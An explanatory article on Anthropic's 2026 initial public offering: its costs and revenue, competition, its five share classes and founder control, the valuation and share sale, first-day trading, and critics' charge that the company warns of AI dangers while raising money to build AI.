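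Office workers are a less developed market. Business users who do not write code spent an average of less than $75 a month, according to Rijo (2026) in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*.

### Competition, prices and Opus 5

Anthropic listed being forced to cut token prices as a risk, though its accounts suggest that it could afford some cuts. Kahn put the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. He also gave $9.7 billion for the computing used to develop future models, but that is more than the $8.95 billion Franzen gave for all computing, so it probably includes other research costs, such as salaries.

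If serving customers really costs so little, Anthropic could cut prices sharply and still make money on each request. But it would then have less for research, where most of its money goes. Competitors can read the same accounts, and Parekh expected OpenAI to set its prices with Anthropic's margins in mind.

The prospectus contains few figures on individual models. One is that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, which had come out only about two months earlier. Anthropic had given the same figure when it launched Opus 5.5. A customer who switches has to run about two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same amount.

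Frequent releases can also cause problems for customers. According to Rijo, Anthropic's listed risks included retiring models that customers had built their work around and changing usage limits.

Mowshowitz partly blamed the models for the weak third quarter. He wrote that people disliked Opus 5 and its two predecessors, that Anthropic's policy of keeping customers' data made Fable less attractive, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentioned claims that use falls in the summer. In Ramp's data, however, businesses were spending more on Opus 5 than on Fable 5 within a month. His explanation could still hold if customers chose Opus 5 for its price without liking it much, or if it mainly replaced spending on Fable 5.

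Anthropic's long-term plan for competing is to have AI do more of the work of improving AI. Mowshowitz described this as the core of the business plan and reported that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if the approach failed. The statement is among the most important in the prospectus because Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower progress six weeks earlier.

### Who controls the company

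Anthropic has five classes of stock, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out on its cover.

| Class | Holder | Voting rights | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company organized by the seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
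| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses most of the directors. The founders can win any general shareholder vote, including elections for the remaining board seats, however few ordinary shares they own. Public shareholders therefore have a claim on the company's value but almost no say in how it is run.

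This protects Anthropic from shareholders who might want it to release a model sooner or spend less on safety. It also leaves nobody outside the company with much power to stop the founders. As Mowshowitz read the rules, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and the trust takes over only after enough founders have left. He thought the trust looked sound for overseeing a company but not for overseeing AI safety.

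### From $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion

In early October, some prospective investors reportedly considered $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion a fair valuation. Tully still gave that range on October 27. By the next day, Parekh was reporting that some investors were discussing $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion.

On November 10, Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, which valued it at up to $1.4 trillion, at a time when AI stocks were falling (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). The falling stocks and the slower third quarter are likely reasons for the lower range. Banks also often start low so that they can raise the price if demand is strong, as they did here.

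Anthropic did not state a valuation on the cover of the prospectus, and estimates depend on which shares are counted. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) gave a figure of $1.02 trillion, based on the 13.1 billion shares that would exist after the sale and the top price of $78. Including the roughly 2.8 billion shares promised to employees raised the figure to $1.24 trillion. The press figure of $1.4 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, roughly two billion more than that count. Shares that Anthropic expects to issue to noteholders or partners might account for the difference, but the post drew only on the prospectus's cover and its summary of the offering.

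The price range valued Anthropic at roughly $965 billion on the narrowest share count, about the same as private investors had valued it in May. The share count used by the press gave a valuation almost 50% higher.

### The sale

Demand was stronger than the price range suggested. The day before pricing, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still offered 825 million shares. Anthropic then sold 980 million at a price above the range, and the banks bought another 147 million.

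| | Terms on November 17 | Price set on November 18 | Final total on November 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 825 million | 980 million | 1,127 million |
| Price | $70 to $78 | $83 | $83 |
| Total raised | $57.8 to $64.4 billion | $81.3 billion | $93.5 billion |
| To Anthropic, before fees | $56.1 to $62.5 billion | $79.4 billion | $91.6 billion |
| To selling shareholders | $1.7 to $1.8 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |

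All the extra shares came from Anthropic. Existing shareholders sold only 2.4% of the 980 million shares, so the offering was almost entirely a way to raise money for the company rather than for early investors to cash out. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary investors, according to Revell (2026) in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*.

Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price in a private sale: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). All of them make chips or rent out computing power, so some of their money is likely to return to them as Anthropic pays for its computing. Their purchases are therefore weaker evidence of the shares' value than purchases by investors who sell nothing to Anthropic.

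Anthropic received about $117.6 billion from the two sales before fees, enough to cover about a quarter of the $441 billion in computing bills it cannot cancel.

The offering beat SpaceX's June record even without the banks' extra shares, though SpaceX still had the higher valuation. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, called Anthropic the first public company that mainly makes frontier AI models, which made the sale a test for the rest of the industry. The $1.5 trillion valuation was about 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue, close to the 20 times that private investors had paid in May.

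### The first day of trading

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19 under the symbol ANT. They opened at $111.50, which put the company on track for a valuation of $2 trillion, according to Euronews. Its bankers had suggested that figure in the summer, but investors had since backed away from it. The valuation was about 30 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

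If Anthropic had sold its 956 million shares at the opening price, it would have raised about $27 billion more. It probably could not have raised that much, because an opening price reflects only the orders matched that morning, and selling almost a billion shares at once usually requires a discount.

The banks had a 30-day option to buy an extra 147 million shares, and they took all of them by November 20. Banks in an IPO typically sell about 15% more shares than the company has issued. If the price falls below the offer price, they buy those shares back on the market, which supports the price. If the price stays above it, they buy them more cheaply from the company. Their quick decision suggests they did not expect the shares to fall back to $83 soon.

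### Raising money while warning of danger

In September, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. Ten weeks later, Anthropic completed the largest IPO in history, largely to pay for the computing that makes models better. Critics saw a contradiction between the essay and raising money for that purpose.

A statement organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety appeared on November 18, the day Anthropic set its share price. The signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and objected that it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web. The organizers also pointed to Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the center counted more than 1,000 signatures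 by November 24.

The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they presumably did not agree on what Anthropic should do instead. That weakens the statement as a proposal, but the prospectus still supports its charge of inconsistency, because Anthropic told investors that its business depended on AI that helps to build better AI.

Anthropic says slowing down works only if the whole industry does it. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would not adopt Amodei's proposals on its own, except for letting outside evaluators work inside it. Anthropic had started doing that in October, when it gave six people from METR access similar to an employee's. It could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto the reports.

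On the roadshow, the company argued that it could manage the risks of AI while running a viable business. Amodei also gave investors a hopeful picture of what AI could do, an "age of miracles", according to Dina. The company's argument has some force, because if Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI and Google would carry on, and Anthropic would lose its revenue and much of its influence over how others build AI. But every competing company can make the same argument, so it gives none of them a reason to stop first.

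It is also unclear how much Anthropic could slow down if its rivals agreed to. Its shareholders could not force it to hurry, because the founders control the general vote and the trust chooses most of the board. Its computing contracts are a stronger constraint, because the company has to pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it, and needs fast-growing revenue to do so. With well over $200 billion in cash after the sale, it could cover the bills through a few years of slower growth, but probably not for the full length of the contracts. Anthropic would therefore find it easier to keep an agreement that limited the training of new models but let companies continue selling existing ones.

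Anthropic warned investors about the dangers of AI, but how clearly it did so is disputed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses*, highlighted the September draft's warning that AI could end humanity. Mowshowitz found that the published version mentioned this only briefly and treated most safety problems as ordinary business risks. He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal company.

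According to Franzen, Anthropic warned investors that people might be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of its agents, and that a severe AI incident could cause more damage than the insurance industry could cover. It also disclosed that in October the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information about consumer protection, privacy and product safety. Investors had this information when they bid the price above the range.
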